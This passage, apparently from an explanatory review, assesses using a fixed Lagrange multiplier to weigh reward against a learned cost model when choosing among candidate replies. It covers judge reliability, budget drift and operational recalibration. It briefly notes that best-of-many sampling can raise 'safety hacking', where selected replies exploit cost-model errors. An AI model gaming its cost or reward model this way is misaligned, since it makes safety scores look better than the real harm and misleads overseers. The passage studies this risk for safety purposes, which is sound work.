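GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, found little difference between replies at λ = 0, at the calibrated value and at a much higher value. The paper argues that this judge conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This is plausible, but λ may also have changed features of the replies that the learned cost models detect and other judges don't. The scoring models came from largely the same research group as the data used to train the calibrated cost model, so their agreement is limited evidence that harm really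 fell.

In operation, the system needs a reward and a cost score for every candidate reply, but it doesn't compare its average cost with the budget. λ is a fixed price, so if users start sending more dangerous prompts, the average cost can rise above the budget and stay there. The 97.5th percentile guards against a misleading sample of the old prompts, not against new ones. Sampling more replies per prompt could also increase safety hacking by finding more replies that the cost model misjudges.

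An outdated λ is easier to fix than an outdated policy. The 10,000 resampled searches took about two minutes, so an operator could recalibrate λ regularly, but would first have to generate and score replies to recent prompts.

These studies used simulated patients, phone networks and robots, and small open language models that academic researchers had adapted. None documents a multiplier in the training or operation of a commercial developer's released model, so whether large AI developers use Lagrange multipliers in their released models remains an open question.
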